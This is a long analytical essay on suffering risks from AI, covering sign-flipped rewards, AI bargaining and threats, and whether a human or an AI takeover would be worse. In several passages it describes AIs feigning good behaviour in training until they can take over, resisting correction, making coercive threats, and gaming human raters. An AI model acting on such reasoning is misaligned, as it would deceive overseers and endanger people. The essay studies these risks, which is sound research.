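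Humans could also survive under a misaligned AI whose values were very different from theirs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions that aliens the AI met might compensate it for keeping humans alive, though the paper also lists reasons for the AI to kill people, such as making a takeover more effective. An AI that spared people as part of a trade wouldn't be a near miss, so the percentages in the table are upper limits on the share of near misses.

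Even if near misses made up a small share of the futures where humans survive, they could account for most of the expected suffering in those futures if they were bad enough. In the 4.8% example, surviving under an aligned AI is 20 times as likely as surviving under a misaligned one, so the misaligned AI would contribute more expected suffering if it caused more than 20 times as much. If it caused 100 times as much, it would account for 83% of expected suffering in futures where humans survive.

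A near miss could also cause suffering after everyone alive today is dead. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might decide that existing people are an inefficient use of space and replace them with new creatures. Considering only futures in which humans survive would leave out this possibility.

### Separation from hyperexistential risk

One proposed safeguard is to design an AI so that no small error could turn it into one that seeks the worst outcome. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Yudkowsky (2017) uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI that maximizes human values is very close in design to one that minimizes them, because their objectives differ only in sign. Yudkowsky therefore proposes not building an AI that contains a complete description of human values,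 at least until its designers are sure they can make it follow that description correctly.

On Arbital, a website about AI alignment, Yudkowsky discusses an apparent fix for sign errors in an AI's goals. Designers could add a decoy by defining the worst thing in the world as a piece of paper with a particular string of characters on it. If the sign of the whole goal flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than filling it with paperclips.

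However, a working AI would have a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would make the paper unless the AI's goals had singled it out, so the AI could best prevent it from being made by leaving the decoy out of its next version. Designers could instead choose a harmless event that would happen at least once anyway, and give it just enough weight that the AI would spend a little effort preventing it. Even then, the decoy would help only if the error flipped the whole goal. If the error flipped V but not the decoy, the AI would still seek the worst outcome.

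Yudkowsky prefers an AI that carries out limited tasks and avoids any large effect its operators haven't approved. Such an AI wouldn't need to know which outcomes are worse than death, so reversing its goals wouldn't point it towards them. It could still destroy the world by accident, because anything powerful enough to save the world is probably close in design to something that could destroy it. But Yudkowsky thinks far fewer designs would lead to the worst outcomes, and that designers can keep well away from them. In *Suffering-Focused AI Safety*, Gloor (2016) similarly argues that avoiding very bad futures may be much easier than getting everything right. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists research on designs that reduce near-miss risk among the most robust ways to reduce s-risks.

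Developers who train an AI on examples could apply the same principle by having people give the same "bad" label to every outcome at least as bad as death. The AI would learn to avoid these outcomes without learning which is worst. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that such an AI would have no preference if it had to choose between human extinction and something even worse. The AI might also fail to understand why a severely ill person would beg to die.

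Another commenter doubts that an AI can learn what people value without also learning what they want to avoid. To find out whether someone values being free of pain, for example, the AI has to compare that with being in pain. If the commenter is right, keeping this knowledge out of the AI altogether would be impractical, so the separation would have to limit what the AI does with it.

### Language models and human feedback

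Developers of language models often ask people which of several responses is best and train a preference model to predict their choices, rather than writing out a formula for human values. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* explains that developers take an existing language model and replace its final part, which scores tens of thousands of possible words or word fragments, with one that produces a single number called the reward. They train the resulting model to give the preferred response a higher reward than the alternative. A language model can then learn to write responses that get high rewards.

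The reward is a number, so a bug can flip its sign. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how a code change did this while researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model. A flipped reward would normally have produced nonsense, but the same bug also flipped the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its original way of writing, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told the people rating the text to give very low scores to sexually explicit material, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

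The very low scores for explicit text gave the flipped model a clear target. Yudkowsky's single "bad" label would reduce this danger, but developers have good reason to distinguish between degrees of harm. A model that gives medical advice, for example, should treat a fatal mistake as much worse than a trivial one.

The GPT-2 bug prompted the forum discussion about the likelihood of a catastrophic sign flip. One participant thought their initial estimate would have been about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten, and lowered it tenfold after hearing counterarguments. Another saw less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the opposite of the intended goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed. They thought the AI would most likely fail to learn anything, and that people could turn it off if it misbehaved.

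The estimate of 1 in 30,000 is about 33 times Tomasik's threshold, and the lower estimate is below it. His calculation uses the probability that a flip leads an AI to create as much suffering as possible, which neither estimate quite measures. The lower estimate also assumes that the flip has already happened. The participant who gave it said they did not go lower partly because they distrusted such small probabilities.

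Their reassurance applies less well to language models, which know a great deal before feedback training begins. GPT-2 could write fluently before its reward flipped, and a more capable model might have dangerous skills by that stage. But training changes a model gradually, so developers have many chances to test it and stop. OpenAI suggested letting every rater halt training, as workers at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

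A flipped chatbot would also be much less dangerous than a flipped AI with a perfect description of V. If people have compared only ordinary responses, the preference model will give its lowest rewards to offensive or useless answers, and it won't contain a plan for maximizing suffering across the galaxy. But the language model may still have learned about hell and torture from human writing, and emergent misalignment shows that narrow training on bad answers can bring out malicious characters without a flipped sign.

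The GPT-2 project also produced an error more like MisconfiguredMinds. The researchers asked people to choose the best summaries and told them to penalize inaccuracy but not copying. Copying whole sentences was an easy way to be accurate, and raters in a hurry could easily approve copied summaries. The model learned to copy so much that only 2.5% of the sentences in its news summaries were new, compared with 96.7% in human-written ones. The raters strongly preferred the model's summaries to the human ones, but the researchers disagreed.

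Developers could make the same mistake when designing digital minds. If they trained the minds using people's ratings of how happy the minds seemed, and the raters relied on what the minds said about themselves, the training would reward claims of happiness even from minds that were suffering.

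## Conflict and threats between powerful AI systems

An AI that isn't cruel could still cause suffering on purpose if another powerful agent would give something up to prevent it. This possibility is central to the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* describes the Center's main concern as the deliberate creation of suffering during conflict between advanced AI systems.

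Powerful AI systems could come into conflict under human control or after an AI takeover. Rival governments could use AIs to negotiate and fight for them, or several AIs that answer to no one could fight over the same galaxy. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni uses "bargaining" broadly, for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, diplomacy between national AI projects, and negotiations about settling space.

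### How a threat leads to suffering

A threat to cause suffering is useful only against someone who cares about that suffering. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't give up a planet to save a billion minds from torture, so a rival would do better to threaten its paperclips. An AI that served humans would be a better target, because most people would give up a great deal to prevent torture on that scale. If they gave in, the threatener would have no reason to torture anyone. The suffering would happen if they refused and the threatener carried out the threat.

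Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center, models this as a game with the following payoffs.

| | Threat | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | Target −5, threatener +5 | Both 0 |
| Target refuses | Target −10, threatener −2 | Both 0 |

The threatener loses 2 if the target refuses, because causing harm uses resources and may provoke retaliation. Both sides would therefore prefer that the target give in, or that there be no threat at all, than that the threatener carry out the threat. The payoffs cover only these two parties, so the victims' suffering counts only as far as the target cares about it.

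If nobody can make binding commitments, a rational threatener won't carry out the threat, since doing so would lower its payoff by 2 and come too late to change the target's mind. The target knows this and refuses, so making the threat is pointless. But the threatener might be able to bind itself, for example by building a successor that carries out the threat automatically. The target can also bind itself to refuse, which makes a threat pointless if the threatener finds out in time.

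Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 50% chance that the target will give in. Making a binding threat is then worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which is better than the 0 it gets from making no threat. The target expects a threat, and giving in would cost it 5. It thinks that if it commits to refusing, there is a 60% chance that the threatener will notice in time and back off. Refusing is then worth 0.6 × 0 − 0.4 × 10 = −4, which is better than −5. So both sides commit. If neither notices the other's commitment in time, the threatener carries out the threat, and both end up worse off than under a surrender or a truce.

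Clifton compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can win by throwing out the steering wheel in view of the other, so both want to do it first, and they crash if both do it. Close monitoring could make a crash either less or more likely. A country that monitors its rival may discover a doomsday device while the rival is still building it, but a driver has more reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can see it.

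DiGiovanni's 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they total 120%. Each could promise to back down if the demands clashed, but a rival that knew about this promise could exploit it by demanding more, so both may still prefer an unconditional commitment.

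### Why rational agents may fail to settle

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (2022), Clifton gives three main reasons why rational agents might fight when they would all prefer another outcome: private information, an inability to commit to peace, and incompatible commitments. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with broadly human abilities.) Clifton adapts the list from the political scientist James Fearon's work on war and thinks it is complete except for a few implausible cases.

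Private information can make it rational to risk a war. Suppose two AIs, A and B, dispute a resource worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. A would win with a probability of 80% if B were weak and 40% if B were strong. Only B knows its own strength, and A thinks there is a 75% chance that B is weak. A strong B could expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, so it would accept half the resource. A weak B could expect only 20 − 10 = 10, so it would accept a tenth. If A offers half, B accepts either way and A keeps 50. If A offers a tenth, it has a 75% chance of keeping 90 and a 25% chance of a war with a strong B, from which it could expect 40 − 10 = 30. That averages 75, so A does better by offering a tenth and risking the war.

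If A offers half, it gets 50 for certain. If it offers a tenth, a weak B accepts and A gets 90, but a strong B goes to war, which is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to A. The average is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 30 = 75, so A makes the lower offer and accepts a 25% chance of war. Announcing its strength would not help a strong B, because a weak B would make the same announcement.

An inability to commit can cause war even when both sides know everything relevant. If side B will soon become much more powerful, side A may attack now because B can't credibly promise to limit its growth or compensate A later. Commitment also matters when the sides want something they can't divide, such as a holy site. They could draw lots for it, but without a binding agreement the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

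Advanced AIs might solve these two problems better than people can. An AI could let its rival inspect a copy of it, or the two could build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. But an AI may be able to start a war before it can do either, and one that paused to make itself more transparent could fall behind. Clifton adds that some agents' willingness to fight may be so complex that only resource-intensive simulations can reveal it. A rival might also doubt that the copy was genuine. Even perfect honesty wouldn't prevent incompatible commitments, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others will do.

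### AIs with little to lose

Agents are more likely to fight if they don't mind the consequences. An unforgiving AI might prefer to punish a rival indefinitely rather than accept a compromise, and a spiteful one would see the rival's losses as partly making up for its own. Clifton thinks few agents would see no downside at all to conflict, but milder versions of these preferences would still leave fewer deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

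Gloor is particularly worried about AIs that don't care about human values and have little to lose. A paperclip maximizer would consider an empty universe and a human utopia about equally bad, because neither contains paperclips. If it expects one of these outcomes anyway, it can gamble recklessly, since failure would leave it no worse off.

Changing the threatener's loss from carrying out a threat in Clifton's game changes when the threat is worth making. If that loss is c, the threatener expects to gain from making the threat when the chance that the target gives in is greater than c ÷ (5 + c), so a larger loss requires a higher chance.

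| Threatener's loss from carrying out the threat | Chance of surrender needed for a threat to pay |
|---|---|
| 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0 | Any chance at all |

This danger is probably greatest while humans are still in control. A misaligned AI that expects humans to shut it down has little to lose, unlike one that has taken over a galaxy, and it would be facing people who care about suffering. But such a weak AI might be unable to carry out a large threat. Humans could also give it something to lose by offering it some of what it wants in return for peace, as long as the offer didn't reward it for making threats. For example, they could offer a few factories to an AI that wants to make paperclips.

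### Comparing conflict under human control and after a takeover

Whether humans or AIs are in control, there could be one dominant actor or several. A world government could control every AI, or each country could have its own. After a takeover, one AI could rule alone, or several could divide the world between them. Clifton thinks a single dominant actor is safer at first sight, because it would have few rivals left to fight. But he warns that research on international relations suggests the answer is more complicated, and the struggle to become dominant could itself be dangerous.

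The parties' values more clearly affect whether a conflict would involve suffering. The table shows what each kind of rival could threaten.

| Parties | Likely targets of threats | Suffering if someone carries out a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs serving different humans | People, animals or digital minds that either group cares about | Potentially extreme |
| An AI serving humans and a paperclip maximizer | Minds on one side, paperclips on the other | Potentially extreme, if the maximizer carries out its threat |
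| Two AIs indifferent to suffering | Factories, territory and computing power | Mostly incidental |
| Two AIs that almost share human values | Minds that either AI cares about | Potentially extreme |

Clifton comes close to saying that human control is worse in this respect, writing that failures of cooperation among powerful agents that represent human values may be particularly harmful when they involve threats. This applies to AIs that act for humans, but it could also apply after a takeover by AIs that had acquired human values, since an AI with kind values would be just as vulnerable to threats as a kind government.

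An AI that no one controlled might be able to escape this problem by changing its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI could have reason to do so to make threats more effectively or to resist blackmail. If it cared slightly about suffering, it might remove this concern so that rivals couldn't exploit it. That would protect it from blackmail but leave it with no reason to prevent suffering from other sources. Humans would find it much harder to stop caring about torture, and few would want their AIs to stop caring about it.

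Humans may also bargain badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. People typically reject unfair offers even though it costs them money, which Clifton says is equivalent to carrying out a threat that gains them nothing. He also cites an experiment in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they couldn't enforce commitments. He doesn't expect the humans overseeing AIs to use rational bargaining strategies consistently.

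AIs might handle threats more competently than human rulers, but Clifton warns that training methods similar to evolution could give them humanlike bargaining habits. AIs also lack some of the signals that people evolved to make their intentions believable, such as visible anger.

Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that private information and commitment problems are especially likely to cause a war between humans and AIs. AI abilities are hard to measure, people can't easily see how AI systems work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same information. Such a war could happen before anyone knew whether humans would keep control, so it's unclear whether to count its harms under human control or AI takeover.

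Threats that involve suffering seem more dangerous under human control than after a takeover by indifferent AIs, if the number of rival powers is the same. But a single human government would probably be safer than several AIs with humanlike values. Adding conflict to Tomasik's figures would therefore probably make human control look worse relative to a takeover by an indifferent AI. How much worse would depend on how likely anyone is to carry out a large-scale threat, and Baumann considers that very unlikely.

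### When research on conflict would help

Separate research on conflict between AIs is unnecessary if they can avoid costly wars without help, or if aligning them with human intentions is both necessary and sufficient to prevent such wars. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) therefore sets out conditions under which this research would help. It focuses on conflicts that the people in charge of the AIs wouldn't approve of after careful thought, because a ruler's desire for an unjust war is a political problem that better bargaining software won't solve.

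An aligned AI might still start a war that nobody wanted. It could misunderstand how its overseers would weigh a bad deal against a fight, or gradually distort their preferences while advising them. Normally it could ask its overseers before doing anything irreversible, but a disaster might make that impossible. Developers could also make early design choices that leave the AI unable to make or verify commitments later.

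Removing training that rewards spite might make an AI less inclined to fight, even if alignment fails. Developers could do this without predicting the AI's exact goals, but they would have to do it before the AI learned to behave well merely to protect those goals.

Clifton and colleagues accept that there is reason to leave some of this research to aligned AIs, which might do it much faster than people. But an AI might make a disastrous commitment before anyone had asked it to study bargaining, and misaligned AIs might never help. The researchers therefore favour guidance for the people overseeing early AIs, including advice on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to discourage.

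### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal gives threateners something harmless to threaten. Developers could make an AI dislike simulated clouds, for example, and treat a threat to simulate them as seriously as a threat to torture people. If the AI refused to give in and the threatener carried out its threat, the only result would be some simulated clouds.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea of surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post in 2017. Yudkowsky independently developed a similar idea, a decoy for an AI whose goals flip.

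In Clifton's version of the game, the threatener loses 1.9 instead of 2 if it carries out a threat against the surrogate goal. The AI is equally likely to give in to either threat, so the threatener prefers the one with the smaller loss. If the AI refuses and the threatener carries out that threat, the AI's owners lose nothing they value, instead of losing 10. In the earlier example, where the threatener had a 40% chance of following through after a refusal, this would reduce the target's expected loss from 4 to 0.

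A surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless, but it doesn't stop anyone from making threats. The AI must still give in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. If it refused more often, threats against the surrogate goal would be less effective, and the threatener would go back to threatening people. The AI's owners therefore still lose resources to extortion.

It is also hard to convince a threatener that the surrogate goal is real. Others probably won't be able to read an advanced AI's goals easily, so the AI may have to demonstrate them through actions that sacrifice something it values. An AI might also adopt a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. Since each new goal has to be a slightly more attractive target than the last, the AI could end up giving away much more than it would with only one. Surrogate goals would also do little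 to deflect a sadist or a vengeful AI, who would want to cause suffering rather than simulate clouds.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use such improvements by default, but doesn't think this is certain enough to rely on.

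Another example is a simulated war. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, and would each lose 20 by fighting. On average, a real war would be worth 40 to the first country and 20 to the second. If they simulated the war and honoured the result, these figures would rise to 60 and 40. The simulation would have to leave out conscious soldiers, or it could create the suffering it was meant to avoid.

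These methods don't require agents to agree on what is fair. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a superintelligent successor. One insists on 50% of the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree in advance that if the talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without using the device. Both would prefer this to the device going off, though the outcome could still be violent.

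Each side may still have reasons to refuse a safeguard. If failure becomes less harmful, a rival may demand more, just as people with insurance may take more risks. Agreeing to a safeguard could also encourage aggression from rivals that haven't agreed to it. The parties might each insist on a different safeguard, so they would have to bargain over that too.

One response to the first worry is for an AI to make the same demands whether or not the other side accepts the safeguard. This may not be enough, since an AI might demand 60% in either case only because it expected the safeguard to protect it. If it had known that its rival would refuse, it might have demanded only 50%. Researchers disagree about whether an AI must also rule out this kind of influence.

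*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* reports the more optimistic result that agents transparent enough to each other can plausibly each have their own reasons to adopt a strategy that avoids catastrophic failure. If all of them adopt it, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. The proof assumes that agents commit independently and can verify how their rivals would have responded to other commitments. It also depends on the agents' beliefs about rivals that refuse to take part.

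Developers could accidentally make such safeguards impossible. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that forbids its AI from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against misalignment, but if a war killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans. Developers would then have to make sure that a misaligned AI couldn't use the exception to change its values in other ways.

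Better tools for making commitments could also do harm if they made commitments more believable but not perfectly reliable. Agents might then make more threats without avoiding enough wars to compensate. A safe Pareto improvement only has to benefit the parties to the bargain. If neither of them cares about digital minds, both could be better off while those minds continue to suffer.

The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current language models make commitments that would rule out these safeguards. In his agenda, DiGiovanni proposes starting with ordinary conversations and moving on to negotiations between AI agents that delegate work to other agents. In his experience, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, although they help with some tasks. He expects clear failures in perhaps only a small share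 of high-stakes negotiations and is unsure how much tests of today's models can reveal about future ones.

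## What seizing power reveals about the values of humans and AIs

How humans or AIs in power would treat digital minds depends largely on their values. To compare human takeover with AI takeover, we have to estimate the values of the people or AIs who would try to seize power. The values of an average person or AI are a poor guide, because most people would never try to take over the world, and most AI systems might not either.

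Davidson makes this comparison in a research note published in January 2025 and updated that May. His argument is about human takeover, so it has little bearing on control of AI by elected governments.

### How selection can reverse a comparison

Suppose we scored the values of humans and AIs by ordinary human moral standards, with higher scores for better values. Suppose also that human scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. AI scores average 60, but their standard deviation is 30, because AIs could turn out very different from each other. Only humans and AIs that score below 30 seize power when they can.

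| | Average score | Share below 30 | Average score of those below 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50 | 2.3% | 26 |
| AIs | 60 | 16% | 14 |

The average AI has better values than the average human, but the average AI that seizes power has worse values than the average human who does. This is because most of the humans below 30 are only just below it, while many of the AIs are far below it. Davidson illustrates the same effect with a graph of two curves and a cut-off.

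The result depends on how much the human scores vary. If they also had a standard deviation of 30, the humans who seized power would average 12, slightly worse than the AIs.

The human curve shows real differences among eight billion people, while much of the width of the AI curve comes from our ignorance about systems that nobody has built yet. If a company runs millions of copies of one model, they may all have similar values. In that case, we would learn from a takeover what kind of AI the company had built, but the takeover would not have selected the worst of many different AIs.

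Chance can still produce different goals even when training is otherwise identical. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained more than 1,000 simple agents to find an object in a maze, then tested them in over 10 million episodes. When the agents had to choose between an object of the familiar colour and one of the familiar shape, they tended to go by colour. But repeating the same training with a different random seed could change an agent's preference, and some outliers appeared only about once in 500 agents. These agents are far simpler than language models.

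### Why Davidson expects AIs to behave better than humans

Davidson observes that current AI models are humble, cooperative and kind, while people fall far short of their own moral standards. He attributes the difference to what each gains from behaving badly. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from selfishness when they aren't caught. Developers try to reward AIs only for being helpful, harmless and honest, and can monitor them much more closely than a society can monitor its members.

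A commenter on Davidson's note on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, cites experiments that partly support him. In the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. Results varied between models in a game about donating to others, where groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate but GPT-4o agents ended up betraying each other. These are old models, and the commenter notes that they had nothing to gain or lose, unlike the people in such experiments.

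Future AIs may be less kind if developers train them mostly on tasks a computer can score, such as writing software. Davidson expects this training to produce drives that make AIs productive, such as a desire to use resources well or a dislike of projects falling behind schedule. An AI with these drives might use most of the future for things people consider worthless. Davidson still expects it to care somewhat about being helpful and honest. He suggests training coding AIs in simulated companies, where they would have to deal with colleagues and customers.

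Several people on LessWrong doubt that good behaviour is evidence of good values. One argues that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because that would help it survive until it could take over. Training would then reward a kind AI and a paperclip maximizer equally. Another argues that Claude is only a character that the underlying model plays, and that the same model can play bad characters too. This fits the experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a little harmful training brought such characters out. Someone else replies that an AI that plays a kind character in every relevant situation has become kind, but no one has observed how an AI behaves when it has just taken over the world.

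In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief forum posts, Barnett defends the more optimistic reading. He concedes that GPT-4 might be lying about its motives, or might predict what moral people would say without caring about morality. But he finds it more plausible that alignment generalizes well to new situations, as many other properties of machine learning models do. That is a reasonable default assumption for a chatbot that can't gain much by pretending, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that could take over, since such an AI might gain a great deal by pretending.

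### Disobedience is weaker evidence of bad values

Davidson thinks his graph is misleading, because someone with good values might also seize power. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would want power to do more good. Respect for laws, property and other people's freedom stops most people. The equivalent in an AI is corrigibility, the willingness to let humans correct it or shut it down.

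An AI takeover would be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI's other values were bad. Training might fail to make an AI corrigible for reasons that don't affect whether it gives the AI good values. Some researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think corrigibility is unnatural for a capable agent, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody interferes. This difficulty might not apply to giving an AI kind goals.

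To include this point in the earlier example, suppose that the curves for values stay the same, but the least cooperative 16% of AIs and 2.3% of humans seize power. If cooperativeness and good values were perfectly correlated, the averages would be the same as before. The table shows what happens if the correlation is weaker, assuming that it is equally strong in humans and AIs.

| Correlation between cooperativeness and good values | Average score of AIs that seize power | Average score of humans who seize power |
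|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 50 |
| 0.3 | 46 | 43 |
| 0.6 | 33 | 36 |
| 1 | 14 | 26 |

AIs that seize power have better values than humans who do if the correlation between willingness to seize power and bad values is below about 0.45. No one can yet measure this correlation in AIs capable of taking over. It may be stronger in humans, whose willingness to break rules often comes from caring too little about others.

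The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replies to Davidson that the conclusion holds if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. He thinks alignment would probably be easy if developers only trained AIs to imitate human text and added a small amount of feedback training. But he expects them to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning that rewards an AI for results, which he considers much more dangerous. Davidson asks whether this makes a takeover worse or only more likely, and is told that it does both.

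If so, a takeover would also be evidence that alignment was hard. Suppose we think easy and hard alignment are equally likely, and that the probability of takeover is 5% if alignment is easy and 80% if it is hard. Given that a takeover happens, the probability that alignment was hard rises from 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 94%

Most takeovers would then come from AIs whose values had also gone badly wrong. Someone who already thought alignment was almost certainly hard would learn little from the takeover. One commenter takes this position and expects any AI capable of taking over to have close to random goals.

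### Would the AI's goals be alien?

Davidson doubts that AIs will care about things that make no sense to people. He thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn, and that developers will mostly succeed in making AIs pursue goals that people recognize as good. Learning more about the world could change an AI's goals in strange ways, but it has changed human morality too.

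A critic in the LessWrong discussion points out that reinforcement learning often produces goals that trainers didn't intend, as when a system that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Another commenter replies that this shows only that AIs may not care about what people want them to care about, since people easily understand what a ruler is. The critic accepts this point but expects the goals of more complex systems to be harder to understand, and admits having no strong evidence for this.

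An AI's unintended goal can be terrible by human standards even if it is familiar to humans. If an AI filled the universe with measuring rulers, most people would find the result as worthless as a universe full of something they had no word for. But that universe might contain hardly any suffering, depending on how the AI made the rulers.

### What kind of human would seize power?

Humans who seized power would also differ from the average. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and high in the dark triad of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He cites no study for this, but someone willing to rule everyone else by force would plausibly care unusually little about whether others consent.

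Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors*, make a more detailed case that such people are dangerous. They add sadism to the other three traits and argue that ruthlessness can help people gain power. Their main historical examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They worry that a malevolent leader with advanced technology could cause an s-risk, and recommend developing tests of malevolence that people can't easily cheat, so institutions could screen candidates for powerful positions. The historical argument is limited because nobody could give these dictators a personality test, and ideological fanaticism may explain some of the same atrocities.

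Davidson suggests that human dictators might behave better once their power was secure. Selfish people often hurt others to get money, status or security, and someone who already ruled the world and had extraordinary technology would have less to gain by doing so. But this wouldn't restrain sadists or people who want revenge, because hurting others is their goal. Davidson considers these motives much less likely in an AI, since alien values wouldn't include them and developers would try not to encourage them.

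To cause an s-risk, a cruel ruler would also have to care about what happens far away. One LessWrong commenter argues that power-seekers usually care about the people around them, not about other galaxies. In this view, a bad human takeover would make life terrible wherever the dictator was watching and somewhat worse within easy communication range, but leave most of the universe fairly good. Another commenter objects that many people have ugly views about how everyone should live, and that a dictator might not let anyone settle distant galaxies. A selfish enough dictator might convert all the matter there into stores of energy to prolong their own life.

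These two pictures imply very different amounts of suffering. If a dictator tormented all eight billion people on Earth but left the rest of the universe free, the suffering would be horrific but tiny on a cosmic scale. Emptying the other galaxies might even prevent suffering there. A ruler who wanted every unbeliever in the universe to suffer would be far more dangerous, even if they were less cruel to the people around them.

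Who takes over also depends on how they get hold of the AI. A commenter on Davidson's note imagines that AI companies avoid using their models for AI research because of safety concerns but fail to secure the models' weights, the numbers that training produces. The people most likely to seize power would then be those willing and able to steal from large companies or governments. With better security, power might instead go to company executives or officials, who could still be ruthless but wouldn't have been selected for their willingness and ability to steal.

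Davidson gives no figure for how much worse human takeover might be than AI takeover, or for how much suffering either would cause. His longer work on AI-enabled coups focuses on how they could happen and how to prevent them.

### An empty universe and a cruel empire

The same critic who raises unintended goals also argues that AI takeover is much more likely to end in human extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to go extinct. Davidson mentions in passing that some people might not object to extinction in itself. A LessWrong user goes further, arguing that we can't learn from history what a human with absolute power would do, since nobody has ever had it. Hitler protected his inner circle while committing genocide, but he needed their cooperation. If he could have replaced anyone on Earth with a machine he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

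The critic replies that most human desires beyond physical needs involve other people. For example, a dictator who wants to be feared needs people to fear them. The other side predicts that AIs will be at least as satisfying as human companions, so a dictator might replace people with them. The critic also values survival because a bad society could improve later, while extinction is permanent. Some of the others add that human dictators die and can change their minds, though a dictator with powerful AI might become immortal and ask the AI how to make their rule permanent.

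Most people would consider survival under a dictator better than extinction, but it could involve more suffering. An empire with billions of happy citizens and a few million tortured prisoners contains a great deal of suffering, while an empty universe contains none. Some dictators' need for people to fear them may make them both less likely to cause extinction and more likely to cause suffering.

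Suppose nine in ten AI takeovers would leave a universe of unconscious machinery, and the tenth would create a happy civilization. Suppose also that nine in ten human takeovers would create a happy civilization, and the tenth would create one that also tortures its ruler's enemies. Human takeover would then be far more likely to produce a happy civilization without torture (90% versus 10%), but AI takeover would be better if only suffering counts. However, the machinery left by a real AI takeover could include minds that suffer.

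Davidson's argument that humans are more likely than AIs to be sadistic or vengeful bears directly on suffering. His claim that AIs will probably value things people recognize as good is relevant mainly to whether the future has value by human standards. Such values might even increase expected suffering by making near misses more likely.

Even when judging by ordinary human standards, readers draw different conclusions from the same arguments. Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. The commenter who used to work at the Center on Long-Term Risk thinks human takeover would be better in expectation, though with considerable uncertainty. The commenter also warns that people are reading a title that says human takeover "might" be worse as a claim that it would be worse on average.

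### Could a human ruler borrow an AI's competence?

Davidson also expects an AI that seized power to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human. It would have to be extremely intelligent to take over, so it would probably be better at handling threats, binding commitments and technologies that could destroy civilization by default. He considers this difference very important.

But Davidson acknowledges that a human who followed an AI's advice could do equally well. A human who took over with AI would have such advice, so the AI's advantage depends on how often the human would ignore it. Someone who had just taken over the world might have a high opinion of their own judgement, or surround themselves with AIs that told them what they wanted to hear.

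Competence reduces suffering only when the suffering comes from a mistake. A skilful negotiator might avoid a war in which both sides would have tortured digital minds. But an AI indifferent to suffering would have no reason to remove it from an experiment that already worked, and a competent sadist would cause more suffering than an incompetent one.

### Is an unaligned AI worse from an impartial view?

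In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett (2024) asks whether human values deserve preference. His post is about AIs that don't share human preferences, whether or not they seize power. He considers total utilitarianism, which counts the well-being of every mind equally, and two other views, one that gives more weight to the survival of the human species and one that gives more weight to people alive today.

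Preventing AIs from replacing humans is clearly good on the two human-centred views. Barnett thinks that on total utilitarianism, the value of technical alignment work is very uncertain and plausibly close to zero, because an AI civilization could contain as much well-being as a human one and utilitarians don't care which species experiences it. The comparison depends partly on whether unaligned AIs would be conscious or create conscious beings, and he finds arguments on both sides.

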